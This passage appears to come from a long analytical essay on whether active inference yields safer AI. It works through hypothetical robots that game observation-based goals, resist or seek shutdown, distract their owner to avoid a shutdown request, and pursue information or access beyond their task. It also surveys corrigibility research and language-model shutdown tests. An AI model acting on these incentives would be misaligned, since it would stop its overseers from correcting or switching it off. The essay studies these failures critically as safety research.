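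In agents without intermediate goals, several failing policies did rank above the successful ones. The agents still mostly reached the target, because they chose each move by its total probability across all policies, and enough policies favoured the right move. The researchers also see a benefit in the fault, since it pushes agents to try neglected plans and learn from them. In an empty grid, this takes a few extra episodes, but a robot holding a knife shouldn't prefer a movement because its result is unclear. The researchers recommend soft goals to limit the problem. Agents with soft goals did slightly better, but the reason is uncertain because spreading out P* also brings it closer to a vague forecast.

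Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing P* is effectively the same as designing a reward function. Soft goals correspond to frequent rewards, hard goals to rare ones, and goal shaping to the long-standing practice of rewarding intermediate steps.

### Whether there is a reward to game

Reinforcement learning agents often exploit flaws in their reward functions. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the many known cases are typically harmless but unintended. Sajid and colleagues claim that active inference "bypasses this problem" by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) similarly contrasts agents that minimise surprise with agents that hack an imperfect reward.

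The frozen lake is a counterexample. When Sajid and colleagues gave their agents a dislike of the hole and no preference for the Frisbee, every agent scored zero. The active inference agent's model specified that the hole was on one of two squares and the Frisbee on the other. Avoiding both squares fully satisfied its preferences, so it wandered until it ran out of moves. A reinforcement learning agent with an equivalent reward and a similar model did the same. Once the researchers added a preference for the Frisbee, the two agents scored 99.5 and 99.8 out of 100.

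A goal defined on observations also gives an agent a reason to interfere with its own sensors. Suppose a robot has to clear crumbs from a floor, and P* gives 0.99 to seeing no crumbs and 0.01 to seeing some. Sweeping works 80% of the time, and the robot then sees the result. It can also point its camera at the ceiling, where there are never any crumbs. The expected free energies are as follows (lower is better):

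| What P* describes | Sweep | Look at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot sees, 0.9 for no crumbs | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| What the robot sees, 0.99 for no crumbs | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| The state of the floor, 0.99 for clean | 0.43 | 4.61 |

With the milder prior the robot sweeps, because finding out whether the floor is clean has some value. A planner that minimised only the translated cost would look at the ceiling in both of the first two rows, so valuing information protects active inference a little here. That protection disappears if the designer strengthens the goal. Defining P* over the state of the floor removes the incentive to look at the ceiling, as long as the robot's belief about the floor stays accurate. An engineer who writes costs can make the same correction.

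A sharp prior also magnifies errors in a learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this for language models that developers train on human ratings. It splits the learned reward into a true part, q, and a spurious part, s, which people happened to reward but don't actually want:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

The trained model then favours each answer in proportion to exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. An engineer who turns a learned reward into a goal prior uses the same exponential. Suppose α is 0.4, washing the dishes has all of the true quality, and hiding them in a cupboard has all of the spurious quality. Washing gets a reward of 0.4 and hiding gets 0.6. Under the resulting P*, hiding is 1.2 times as probable as washing when λ is 1, and 7.4 times as probable when λ is 0.1.

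Friston and colleagues offer a subtler defence in the VERSES white paper, where they describe reinforcement learning as the special case in which an agent has one very precise preference, for reward, and hardly cares about anything else. An active inference agent has preferences over every outcome, so it looks for a state that satisfies many constraints well enough. An agent that wants a warm room, a quiet house and a modest electricity bill may therefore have less reason to pursue any one of them to an extreme. But LeCun's agent also adds up many costs, and a cost can have its minimum at a moderate value. Adding preferences also gives the designer more numbers to get right.

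### Reading a goal prior

The case for legibility is stronger for small models. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Inference* that an observer can inspect an agent's beliefs, preferences, predictions and policies separately and reconstruct why it chose an action. In the frozen lake example, anyone who reads the table can see how strongly the agent prefers a good score. A neural network trained to map images directly to actions has no such table.

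Preferences are readable mainly because the states they refer to have labels, though. Wen, who supports active inference, concedes that in complex environments numerical preferences are "no more transparent than neural network weights". In Pepper, for example, the preferences over states were ordinary probabilities, but the states came from a neural network and had no names. To find out what the agents preferred, the researchers compressed the states into two dimensions, grouped them into clusters and looked at what agents had been doing in each cluster. They learned about the grey walls by measuring what the agents spent their time looking at. LeCun's guardrails have the same weakness when they depend on a learned representation.

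Wen proposes writing beliefs and preferences as separate sentences, which a language model would interpret. One sample preference tells an agent to keep its solutions simple while passing every test. An overseer could read and edit that sentence without knowing any mathematics. But the language model's weights would determine which solutions count as simple, so the preference's meaning would still depend on the opaque part of the system. Wen also has the language model interpret the free-energy formulas in several equivalent forms until the interpretations agree. This check would catch some careless mistakes, but the model could misinterpret a preference the same way each time.

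A readable goal may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Someone who read that an agent disliked holes would probably not predict that it would avoid the Frisbee, because the avoidance resulted from both the goal and the agent's uncertainty about the lake. Inferring the goal from behaviour is no easier. Wilson and colleagues say that when an active inference agent acts strangely, the cause is its beliefs, preferences or model, never its decision rule. If so, an observer still has to work out which of the three is responsible. For example, a robot that leaves an egg on the floor may not care about the egg or may not have noticed it.

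### Changing a goal without changing beliefs

In most discrete active inference programs, P* is a separate list of numbers, so an engineer can replace it without altering the probabilities that describe how the world works. A robot that knows where the eggs are will still know after its owner changes its task from fetching eggs to fetching milk. An engineer can also change the goals of LeCun's agent without altering its world model.

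But changing the goal alters what the agent learns afterwards. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to manage hunger, thirst and oxygen in a 6 × 6 grid. Drinking meant going underwater, which used up oxygen. Some agents had fixed preferences. Others wanted water more as their estimated thirst rose, and food more as their estimated hunger rose. All of them were learning how their bodily signals related to their actual needs, using a rule that did not directly involve preferences.

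The agents with changing preferences kept their needs further from the lethal limits, so they experienced fewer levels of hunger and thirst. Their learned model was worse than the other agents' on average over all levels, but slightly better on the levels they had visited. They survived for 67% of an episode on average, compared with 56% for agents with fixed preferences, although that difference could be due to chance. In a further experiment on 72 new layouts, changing preferences did improve average survival.

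A robot whose owner keeps it out of the kitchen for a year will know little about stoves when the owner lets it back in. Its beliefs about the kitchen won't have changed, but they may be out of date. The scoring fault that Torresan and colleagues found could make this worse, because a plan with unknown results can look better than a familiar one.

The separation between goals and beliefs is weaker in some active inference models of movement. *Predictions not commands*, the paper on the motor system, proposes that the brain moves the body by predicting the sensations of a movement, which reflexes then bring about. Some robot controllers work in a similar way. A robotics paper quoted in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* says that active inference "dispenses with cost functions" because the robot's prior beliefs replace them. In the simplest version, a single variable holds both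 the robot's estimate of where its arm is and its expectation of where the arm should be:

estimate = (w_s × sensor reading + w_g × target) / (w_s + w_g)

Here w_s and w_g are the precisions of the sensor and the goal. If the arm hangs at 0°, the target is 90° and the precisions are equal, the estimate is 45°. The motor moves the arm towards the estimate, the estimate rises with the arm, and both end up at 90°. But if someone holds the arm down, the robot still estimates the arm's angle as 45°. This is wishful inference, because the goal has changed the robot's belief about the arm's current angle.

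Making the sensor nine times as precise as the goal reduces the error to 9°, but some error remains as long as the goal has any weight and the arm is away from its target. An engineer can avoid the problem by storing the estimate and the target separately. A simple test for any design is to change the goal while the robot is standing still and see whether its estimate of its own position changes.

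Discrete agents can fail this test too. In the scheme that Torresan and colleagues use, the probability of a policy depends on how well it explains past observations and on its expected free energy, G. An agent that keeps no record of its actions has to use these probabilities to infer what it has been doing. Suppose a robot's sensors can't tell whether it turned left or right, and the plan that began with a left turn has a G lower by 1. The robot will then assign a probability of 0.73 to having turned left, partly because it would be better off there. Recording its actions would solve the problem. The agents in the grid world kept no record either, but they could see which square they were on.

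### Beliefs and desires

Philosophers have argued about the same separation in people. In the tradition that goes back to David Hume, a belief is supposed to fit the world, so a person should give it up when the evidence goes against it. A desire moves a person to make the world fit it, and they can keep it no matter how much evidence shows that the world is otherwise. A hungry person who finds the kitchen empty should stop believing there is food there but can go on wanting it.

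Klein's dark-room objection was that prediction alone can't supply the desire. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press made a related objection in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that theories which explain everything as prediction lose the difference between expecting something and wanting it. Some defenders, like Van de Cruys and colleagues, reply by treating desires as very precise predictions. Others hold that a predictive mind can contain beliefs and desires as separate states.

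Wilson and colleagues take the second view. They identify beliefs with the agent's probabilities for hidden states and model parameters, and desires with its prior preferences over observations. This fits the discrete agents, which keep their forecasts separate from P*, but not a controller that uses the same variable for its estimate and its target. Whether active inference keeps beliefs and desires distinct therefore depends on which kind of agent an engineer builds.

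Learning preferences by counting also blurs the distinction. Counting past outcomes is a sensible way to estimate how often they occur, but Pepper uses the counts to set preferences, so the agent comes to want the outcomes it has seen most often. Under this scheme, a person who missed the bus every day would come to prefer missing it as well as expect to.

For governance, Wilson and colleagues also propose measuring an agent's degree of agency by its empowerment, the most information its choice of action can carry about its next observation. Their example is a T-maze like the one for Friston's simulated rats, except that the cue is always right. At the start, the two arms offer the same odds, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. If it enters an arm, it is trapped there and its empowerment falls to 0. If it reads the cue, all three actions lead to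 different results, and its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits.

The researchers conclude that physical barriers are the only effective controls on agents with no empowerment, and that governing highly empowered agents requires influencing their preferences. The simulation doesn't support this. The same agent's empowerment can take all three values within two moves, so it depends on the agent's situation at least as much as on its nature. A locked door would stop the agent just as well after it had read the cue. The researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand and didn't compare any methods of control. They also note that in a standard software version of the maze, which distinguishes 24 observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

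Influencing preferences is still a reasonable way to control an agent whose P* is explicit. But it requires a goal prior that people can interpret and that the agent's own experience won't overwrite, and Pepper's preferences over states met neither condition.

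## Self-preservation, shutdown and curiosity

People can correct an agent's preferences only if the agent lets them. A robot that predicts the effects of its actions may also predict what will happen when its owner reaches for the off switch, and it may have a reason to interfere. This worry seems stronger for active inference than for other designs, because the theory behind it is about systems that persist.

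### Persisting and preferring to persist

Supporters and critics sometimes confuse the claim that systems which persist can be described as expecting to persist with the claim that they act to preserve themselves. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that many biological theories address what things must do in order to exist, whereas the free-energy principle starts from things that exist and describes what they must do. That description also fits a stone, which does nothing to avoid a hammer.

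The other claim, that an agent built on active inference must prefer to persist, doesn't follow from the first, although informal language makes it sound as if it does. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) describes anything that exists as "actively seeking evidence for its existence". But it treats writing down a generative model to engineer a system as a further, practical step, and an engineer's model may contain nothing about the agent's survival.

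Some supporters do want to build in a drive to survive. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) propose machines whose programs are inseparable from their hardware, so that what a machine has learned disappears when the hardware fails. They expect large energy savings and describe intelligence as driven by an impetus to keep existing. Engineers could pursue the energy savings without adding a preference for survival. But if switching off such a machine destroyed its knowledge, its owners would hesitate to do it too, since they would have no copy to restore.

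*Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, equates minimising expected free energy with instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The post notes that the theory doesn't fix how far ahead an agent plans, and suggests that the natural horizon is the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI could be unlimited. An agent with that horizon would have many reasons to avoid being shut down. In a real program, though, an engineer chooses the horizon, and AXIOM's is 32 steps. An agent won't act to prevent a shutdown beyond its horizon or missing from its model. If it does foresee a shutdown, its behaviour depends on P*.

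### Illustration: a robot and its off switch

Suppose a robot is tidying a kitchen when its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot can allow the shutdown and next observe "off", or block it, finish the job and observe a tidy kitchen. P* gives 0.01 to an untidy kitchen and divides the other 0.99 between "off" and a tidy kitchen. The result of each choice is certain, so the robot would learn nothing from either, and each score is −ln P* (lower is better). The last column assumes the robot picks its action by softmax with γ = 10.

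| P*(off) | Allow shutdown | Block and finish | Probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | over 0.999 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.24 | over 0.999 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.495 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.41 | under 0.001 |

The gap between the two scores is the largest loss the robot would accept elsewhere to get the outcome it prefers. With P*(off) at 0.01, it would accept a loss of up to 4.59 to keep running. With P*(off) at 0.9, it prefers to be shut down, which causes problems even before the owner reaches for the switch. The robot would press the switch itself rather than tidy, and if it couldn't reach the switch, it might drop plates until the owner pressed it. It is nearly indifferent only when P*(off) is close to 0.495.

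That band also moves whenever the job gets easier or harder, so the designer would have to reset P*(off) each time. If tidying has a 10% chance of failing, for example, the average cost of carrying on rises from 0.70 to 1.09, and a robot with P*(off) set to 0.495 would choose "off" 98% of the time.

Leaving "off" out of P* doesn't solve the problem. If P* covers only the state of the kitchen and assigns 0.99 to tidy, a shutdown that leaves the kitchen untidy carries a penalty of 4.61, while blocking the shutdown carries a penalty of 0.01. The robot therefore resists shutdown even though it has no preference about its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a remark by Stuart Russell, a co-author, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

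When a robot plans several steps ahead, an engineer has to decide how to score the steps after a shutdown, because a robot that is off observes nothing. Suppose P*(off) is 0.2 and the robot plans ten steps, seeing a tidy kitchen at each one if it stays on. The penalty for staying on is about 0.24 per step, or 2.36 in total. If the program counts "off" at every step, the penalty for shutdown is 16.1 and the robot blocks it. If the program counts "off" only once, the penalty is 1.61 and the robot seeks shutdown. With a horizon of six steps or fewer, the robot would block the shutdown under either rule.

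Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Because death counts as zero reward, the agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks death if they are always negative. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an active inference agent with a finite list of outcomes resembles the second case if its sum ends at shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the same construction as a way to make an agent willingly enter a shutdown state.

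### Making the agent indifferent

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already found both failures in agents that maximise a utility function. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an agent must tolerate or help with a shutdown, avoid deceiving its programmers, report or repair broken safety measures, and ensure that any agents it builds do the same. They proved that if the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some utility to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to get it pressed. The table restates this result in terms of a goal prior.

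They then examined a remedy called utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator in case an AI defects. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives or of the person, unless it didn't care whether they went off. Soares and colleagues produce this indifference by adding a correction to the payoff for shutdown:

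f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

U_N is the utility of the agent's normal task, U_S is the utility of shutting down properly, and a is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. With the correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. For the robot that might fail to tidy, the correction would raise the penalty for "off" from 0.70 to 1.09. A fixed P* can't do this, because the correction depends on the plan and its prospects. An engineer would have to recompute P*(off) for every policy, and P* would no longer be a short list that people can read.

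Even with the correction, the agent has no reason to protect the switch, and it will build a helper that ignores shutdown commands if doing so saves a minute. It also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to odd behaviour. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent values watching the toss at 5. It values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the coin then lands heads in every case where the button isn't pressed. By the same reasoning, the robot could arrange for its owner to shut it down whenever the tidying went badly.

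Other researchers would use shutdown seeking. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would turn itself off instead of harming anyone. The paper acknowledges the danger that the AI would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button but considers it manageable. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) also warns that the agent might make major changes in the world to ensure that its shutdown plan couldn't fail. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), however, drops the usual requirement that agents never cause a shutdown request, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage one.

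A designer could instead make disobedience improbable under P*. Suppose the kitchen prior stays at 0.99 for tidy, and a second prior gives 0.001 to ignoring a shutdown request and 0.999 to everything else. The total penalty is 4.61 for allowing the shutdown and 6.92 for blocking it, so the robot obeys. But if the robot can keep its owner busy in another room, it can prevent the request and reduce the total penalty to 0.01. Soares and colleagues expected this problem with penalties in general, since an agent with a reason to resist will search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. LeCun's guardrail for submission to humans would have the same gap if it penalised only disobedience.

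In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark (2026) argues that this kind of evasion is compatible with good intentions. An agent that is sure of its goal and sees no value in correction gains from any drop in the chance that people will override it. A goal of human welfare would rule out killing them but not managing them. The agent also needs to influence only the few people who hold the override, so the harm counts for very little if its goal is everyone's combined welfare. The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how often real systems would act on it.

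Clark notes that one proposal avoids the argument by rejecting its assumptions about preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley would build agents with incomplete preferences, which don't rank every pair of outcomes. Expected free energy gives every policy a number, so a standard active inference agent would need a different scoring rule to have incomplete preferences.

### Uncertainty about the goal

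Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model an agent that allows a shutdown because it might be wrong about what people want. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose the robot could throw out some papers on the kitchen table. It estimates a 70% chance that the owner wants them gone, which would make throwing them out worth 1, and a 30% chance that they matter, which would make it worth −2. Acting at once has an average value of 0.1, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.7, because the owner stops the robot whenever the papers matter and otherwise lets it go ahead.

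This result holds only if the robot is uncertain and the owner is competent. If the owner makes the wrong decision more than 46% of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. If the robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, it waits only for an owner who is wrong less than 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying a toddler, where a big red off switch would make the child less safe. If the robot models the person's decision as random, waiting is never better than its best alternative.

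A standard active inference agent doesn't have this kind of uncertainty. It may be unsure where the papers are, but it uses its P* as given. A soft P* expresses a mild preference, so giving 0.6 to a tidy kitchen doesn't mean the agent doubts whether the owner wants one. An agent that learns P* by counting, like Pepper, does revise its preferences, but it does so from its own past experience and doesn't treat an owner reaching for the switch as evidence about what it should prefer.

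To make the robot defer to its owner, an engineer would have to model the owner's wishes as a hidden state and the owner's decisions as evidence about them. Epistemic value would then give the robot an added reason to wait for the owner's decision. In the example with the papers, a reliable owner's decision provides 0.61 nats of information. This falls to 0.06 nats when the robot is already 99% certain of the owner's wishes, and the robot might learn just as much by throwing the papers out and watching the owner's reaction.

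Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty is enough to make a system accept correction. They imagine a system that seeks to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether satisfaction is the right goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve a person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

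*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), a proposal from within active inference, runs into this difficulty. It defines a person's well-being as the evidence for that person's own model of the world and describes an agent that tries to keep it high. Such an agent would usually learn to obey, because disobedience tends to surprise people. It might also learn to protect its own existence, because it has to exist to help anyone. But the paper acknowledges that the agent would do what it judged better for people even against their orders, and suggests limiting its powers until it understands them well enough. An agent confident in its judgement could therefore refuse to be shut down if it thought staying on was better for its owner.

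### What curiosity adds

The same paper argues that minimizing expected free energy makes an agent safer. The risk term steers the agent away from outcomes that P* makes improbable, and in unfamiliar situations the agent gathers information before it commits to a course of action. An assistant, for example, might first ask what the user means. A robot that checks whether a bottle contains vinegar or bleach is safer than one that guesses.

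But the robot with the papers would wait for the owner's answer even without epistemic value, as a cost-minimising planner that can branch would read the sign in the maze. Epistemic value also makes irrelevant information attractive, as with the weather sign, and it rewards learning by any method. Dropping a glass is the quickest way to find out whether it is fragile, and only the goal prior discourages the robot from doing so.

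The extra incentive can be large. Suppose the household has a four-digit alarm code, and the robot's model includes the code as a hidden state and treats all 10,000 possible codes as equally likely. Learning the code is worth ln 10,000, or 9.21. Under the kitchen prior, having a tidy kitchen rather than an untidy one is worth only 4.60, so the robot would leave the kitchen untidy to learn a code it has no use for.

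Curiosity also gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it learns nothing while it is off. With P*(off) at 0.495, the robot is indifferent between allowing the shutdown and blocking it. If it also expects to gain one bit of information by staying on, as much as a fair coin toss gives, its probability of blocking the shutdown rises from 0.5 to 0.999. An engineer who tuned P*(off) without accounting for curiosity would therefore get a robot that resists shutdown.

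Whether an agent is curious depends on its model as well as its objective. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines agents whose models have linear dynamics and constant bell-curve noise. Epistemic value is the same for every action these agents could take, so it doesn't affect their choices. It matters again when an agent's location affects how well it can see. A safety reviewer therefore can't tell from the objective alone whether a robot will explore its surroundings.

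Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that an agent can seek power simply to reduce uncertainty. In their example, two regions offer the same immediate reward, but one allows many actions and the other few. A pure reward-seeker might be indifferent, but an agent that values empowerment picks the region with more options. They link this drive to expected free energy in a theoretical argument about AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run.

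Their proof doesn't fully support the conclusion. As the agent learns, it predicts its own best actions better, which raises their measure of empowerment, but the part of the measure that records the agent's influence over the future could stay the same. An agent can also have many options without gaining information, as when a robot stands in a corridor leading to ten empty rooms it has already searched.

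The concern survives in a weaker form, because an agent often needs access in order to learn. In the T-maze that Wilson and colleagues analysed, an agent trapped in an arm can neither influence its observations nor discover anything new. An agent that planned far enough ahead and expected to be curious later would therefore have a reason to avoid traps, keep doors unlocked and hold on to its passwords, even if its present task didn't require any of this.

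Wilson and colleagues propose calculating information gain only for the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. The agent would then no longer be curious about the alarm code. But a robot whose P* includes "off" has a preference about shutdown, so it would still be curious about when its owner is likely to press the switch and whether the switch works. A designer can also reduce or remove the weight on information gain, as the AXIOM researchers did in one variant.

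An objective-driven planner has no curiosity term unless someone adds one. Without it, the planner would ignore the alarm code and value staying on only for the work it could finish. If LeCun's agents had a curiosity cost, they would have the same incentive as active inference agents, but with a separate weight that an engineer could set to zero. Otherwise, both kinds of agent have the same reasons to resist shutdown, because both formalisms penalize an untidy kitchen. Lacking curiosity also has a drawback. LeCun's basic planner can't make its plan depend on the owner's answer, so it would throw out the papers unless a guardrail required it to ask, since acting at once is worth 0.1 and doing nothing is worth 0.

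### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment on whether an active inference agent accepts shutdown or correction. The closest is a grid-world experiment in which Torresan and colleagues varied the goal prior, but it had no off switch and nobody tried to interrupt the agents.

Researchers have run such tests on language models. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave models with access to tools an unfinished task and an explicit shutdown mechanism, and that some models interfered with the mechanism. The paper adds that, in its own test, a model's choice to keep running doesn't show that it has a motive to survive.

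A comparable test for active inference could start with a small grid world that contains a task, an off switch and a simulated owner who sometimes heads for the switch. The agent would need at least four options: let the owner pass, block the way, distract the owner beforehand, or press the switch itself. Researchers would vary P*(off), the planning horizon, how steps after shutdown are scored, and the weight on information. They would also run a cost-minimising planner with the same world model and with costs set to −ln P*, so that any difference in behaviour came from the objective. Adding a second switch that does nothing would let them tell whether an agent was protecting itself or just investigating switches. To test correction, the owner could try to give the agent a new goal prior instead of turning it off.

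Active inference has an advantage here because researchers could break down each plan's score and see whether an agent blocked the owner to finish its task, to avoid the "off" state or to keep learning. With a hand-written model, though, the result would mostly confirm arithmetic like that in the table. The test would be more informative if the agent had to discover what the switch does, because its designers couldn't calculate beforehand how it would represent being off.

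## Claims that active inference gives safe general AI

Several researchers and companies have promoted active inference as a safer route to general AI than deep learning, though nobody seems to have tested whether an active inference agent accepts correction. Friston and his colleagues at VERSES expected safety to come from many agents sharing their beliefs. Wen expects it to come from goals written in plain English, and Noumenal Labs from machines that divide the world into the same objects as people do. Stanhope AI, which Friston co-founded and which is already flying drones, promises less about safety.

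### A network in place of one superintelligence

In the VERSES white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston and colleagues say they expect artificial superintelligence to emerge from a network of robots, sensors, software agents and people. They call the result "shared intelligence". They reject the usual picture of a single machine that resembles an extremely clever person, and point out that intelligence in nature tends to come in groups and layers, as when neurons make up a brain or a colony of slime mould finds its way across a surface.

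Their example is a person locked in a large dark room who feels a tail, then several legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. Six people spread around the room would reach the same conclusion sooner by calling out what they felt, if they all knew what a trunk was and had a word for it. Mathematically, each agent is one part of a huge factor graph. Messages within a part are the agent's inference, and messages between parts are communication. Each agent attends to the messages it expects to learn most from.

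The white paper treats alignment largely as a matter of "sympathetic intelligence", the ability of agents to take one another's perspective because they share parts of a generative model. This would help a robot understand a vague request. But a fraudster also needs a good model of the victim, so understanding what people want doesn't make an agent want it too. Friston and colleagues list predator-prey relationships among the outcomes to avoid, but they don't describe a mechanism that would prevent them.

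They also argue that the network must protect people's individuality "for architectural reasons", because it depends on members with different experiences. That gives the network a reason to keep varied sources of information, but this is a weaker protection than it sounds. Cameras in 10,000 different homes would provide that variety even if the owners couldn't switch them off.

Friston and colleagues' case for auditing is better. If agents hold explicit beliefs about labelled states, an investigator can examine those beliefs after an accident and check them for bias, within the limits on legibility described earlier. They add that biased data would still produce biased systems and that such problems "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means". They call for regulation and for protection against abuses of power.

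Sharing beliefs can also spread mistakes. Suppose six household robots are working out whether a bottle contains bleach or vinegar, and each has evidence that favours bleach by four to one. Starting from even odds, one robot would give bleach a probability of 0.8. If the six pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 4^6 to 1, or 4,096 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.9998. But if all six robots relied on the same photograph of the label, the probability should still be 0.8. Robots that counted each report as new evidence would wrongly be almost certain. A shared generative model makes this worse, because every robot inherits its errors. The white paper mentions a related problem, that agents which prefer certain partners can form echo chambers.

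The objective poses another difficulty. Friston and colleagues explain that maximising model evidence means making the world as predictable as possible, and that agents achieve this together when they can predict one another. A network could predict people better by learning about them or by leaving them fewer choices. Only its preferences would make it favour the first method, so someone still has to specify suitable preferences, P*.

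A network is safer than a single superintelligence in one respect, because a fault in one agent need not disable or corrupt the rest. For the same reason, the network is harder to stop. Switching off one robot doesn't erase the beliefs it has already passed to others, and the network as a whole may have no off switch.

The white paper contains no safety experiment. A version dated January 2024 does contain a timetable:

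| Stage | What the agents would do | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Update their beliefs and plan for both information and preferred outcomes | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plan according to what they would believe after each action | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Recognise the dispositions of users and other agents and take their perspective | 2 years |
| Shared | Form a collective superintelligence with people | 8 years |

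"Sentient" here means only that an agent responds to its senses. Friston and colleagues equate the sophisticated stage with what most people call artificial general intelligence. By their definition, though, the simulated rat that read a cue in a T-maze already planned in a sophisticated way. The stage describes how an agent plans, whereas general intelligence usually refers to the range of tasks a system can learn. If the periods run from January 2024, agents that take their users' perspective were due by January 2026. AXIOM, which VERSES published in 2025, played simple arcade games.

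### The Spatial Web standard

Agents that exchange beliefs need a common format and rules about access. Friston and colleagues proposed labelling each message with its origin, its location in space and the part of the shared model it concerns. They pointed to a standard then in development for the "Spatial Web", a planned network linking software with physical devices and places.

The engineering association IEEE (2025) approved that standard in May 2025. It specifies a way to describe objects and activities, a way to request data about a region of space, and credentials that determine who may read or change what. It also includes a contract language that people can read and machines can execute. A hospital might use these tools to admit a delivery drone only if it had a valid certificate and arrived during certain hours.

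VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* presents the standard as a source of "interoperability, explainability, and governance" for software agents. The claims about interoperability and governance are plausible. Access rules can keep an agent out of places where it could do harm, and they would work equally well for an agent based on a language model or on LeCun's design. But they don't change the agent's objective. A robot allowed in the kitchen could still hide the dirty dishes in a cupboard instead of washing them. The claim about explainability is harder to justify, because a contract can record that a robot entered the kitchen without recording why.

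IEEE's approval isn't independent evidence of safety either. IEEE notes that the standard has the same content as a document supplied by the Spatial Web Foundation. Gabriel René chaired the IEEE working group while he was chief executive of VERSES, which he founded. Content Engine's *Global Standards Organizations Collaborate On Governance and Interoperability Standards* also names him as the foundation's executive director. Companies often help write standards for their own industry, but approval shows only that a committee accepted the specification. Showing that the rules hold would take trials with faulty or hostile agents.

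### Beliefs and goals in English

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen proposes governing a group of agents by writing each agent's beliefs and preferences as sentences and arranging the agents in layers, much like a company. People give preferences to the agent at the top, which turns them into more specific instructions for the agents below. Each instruction has a precision, meaning how firm it is. An agent treats a high-precision instruction as an order but has more freedom to depart from a low-precision one when it meets new evidence. Lower agents report unexpected results to those above them.

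Wen argues that the layers make the system safer because an error in a lower agent can't pass its Markov blanket without approval from above, parallel agents can check important decisions, and every agent inherits preferences that agree with human values. However, the approval step can only block a lower agent's messages, not its actions. If a lower agent controlling a robot's arm drops a knife, rejecting its report won't stop the knife from falling. The supervisor also needs accurate reports to judge what to approve.

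The parallel checks have the same weakness as the six robots with one photograph. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous plans get past all three. If all three run on the same language model and share its blind spots, that share could be close to 10%.

Wen also proposes limiting an agent's resources. In one example, an agent moves on from an unsolved puzzle after noticing that it has used 15 minutes and a million tokens. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from pursuing a task no matter how many resources it takes. But some harmful actions, such as deleting a folder, use few resources, and an agent that is running out of tokens has a reason to skip its safety checks.

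The inheritance of preferences conflicts with another part of the design. When an agent's free energy stops falling, a higher agent may create new agents with different preferences and starting beliefs to escape the dead end. Wen's example changes only a belief, replacing the assumption that a puzzle's operations never alter the number of objects, but the same mechanism can change preferences. Wen wants the safety constraints to be immutable, so the creator agent has to distinguish a constraint from an ordinary preference that is holding up progress, which it does with a language model.

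Wen claims that active inference offers "stronger theoretical guarantees" than Constitutional AI, in which a language model learns from a written list of principles. But a language model that describes its accuracy and complexity in words hasn't calculated either quantity, so its assessment isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on surprise.

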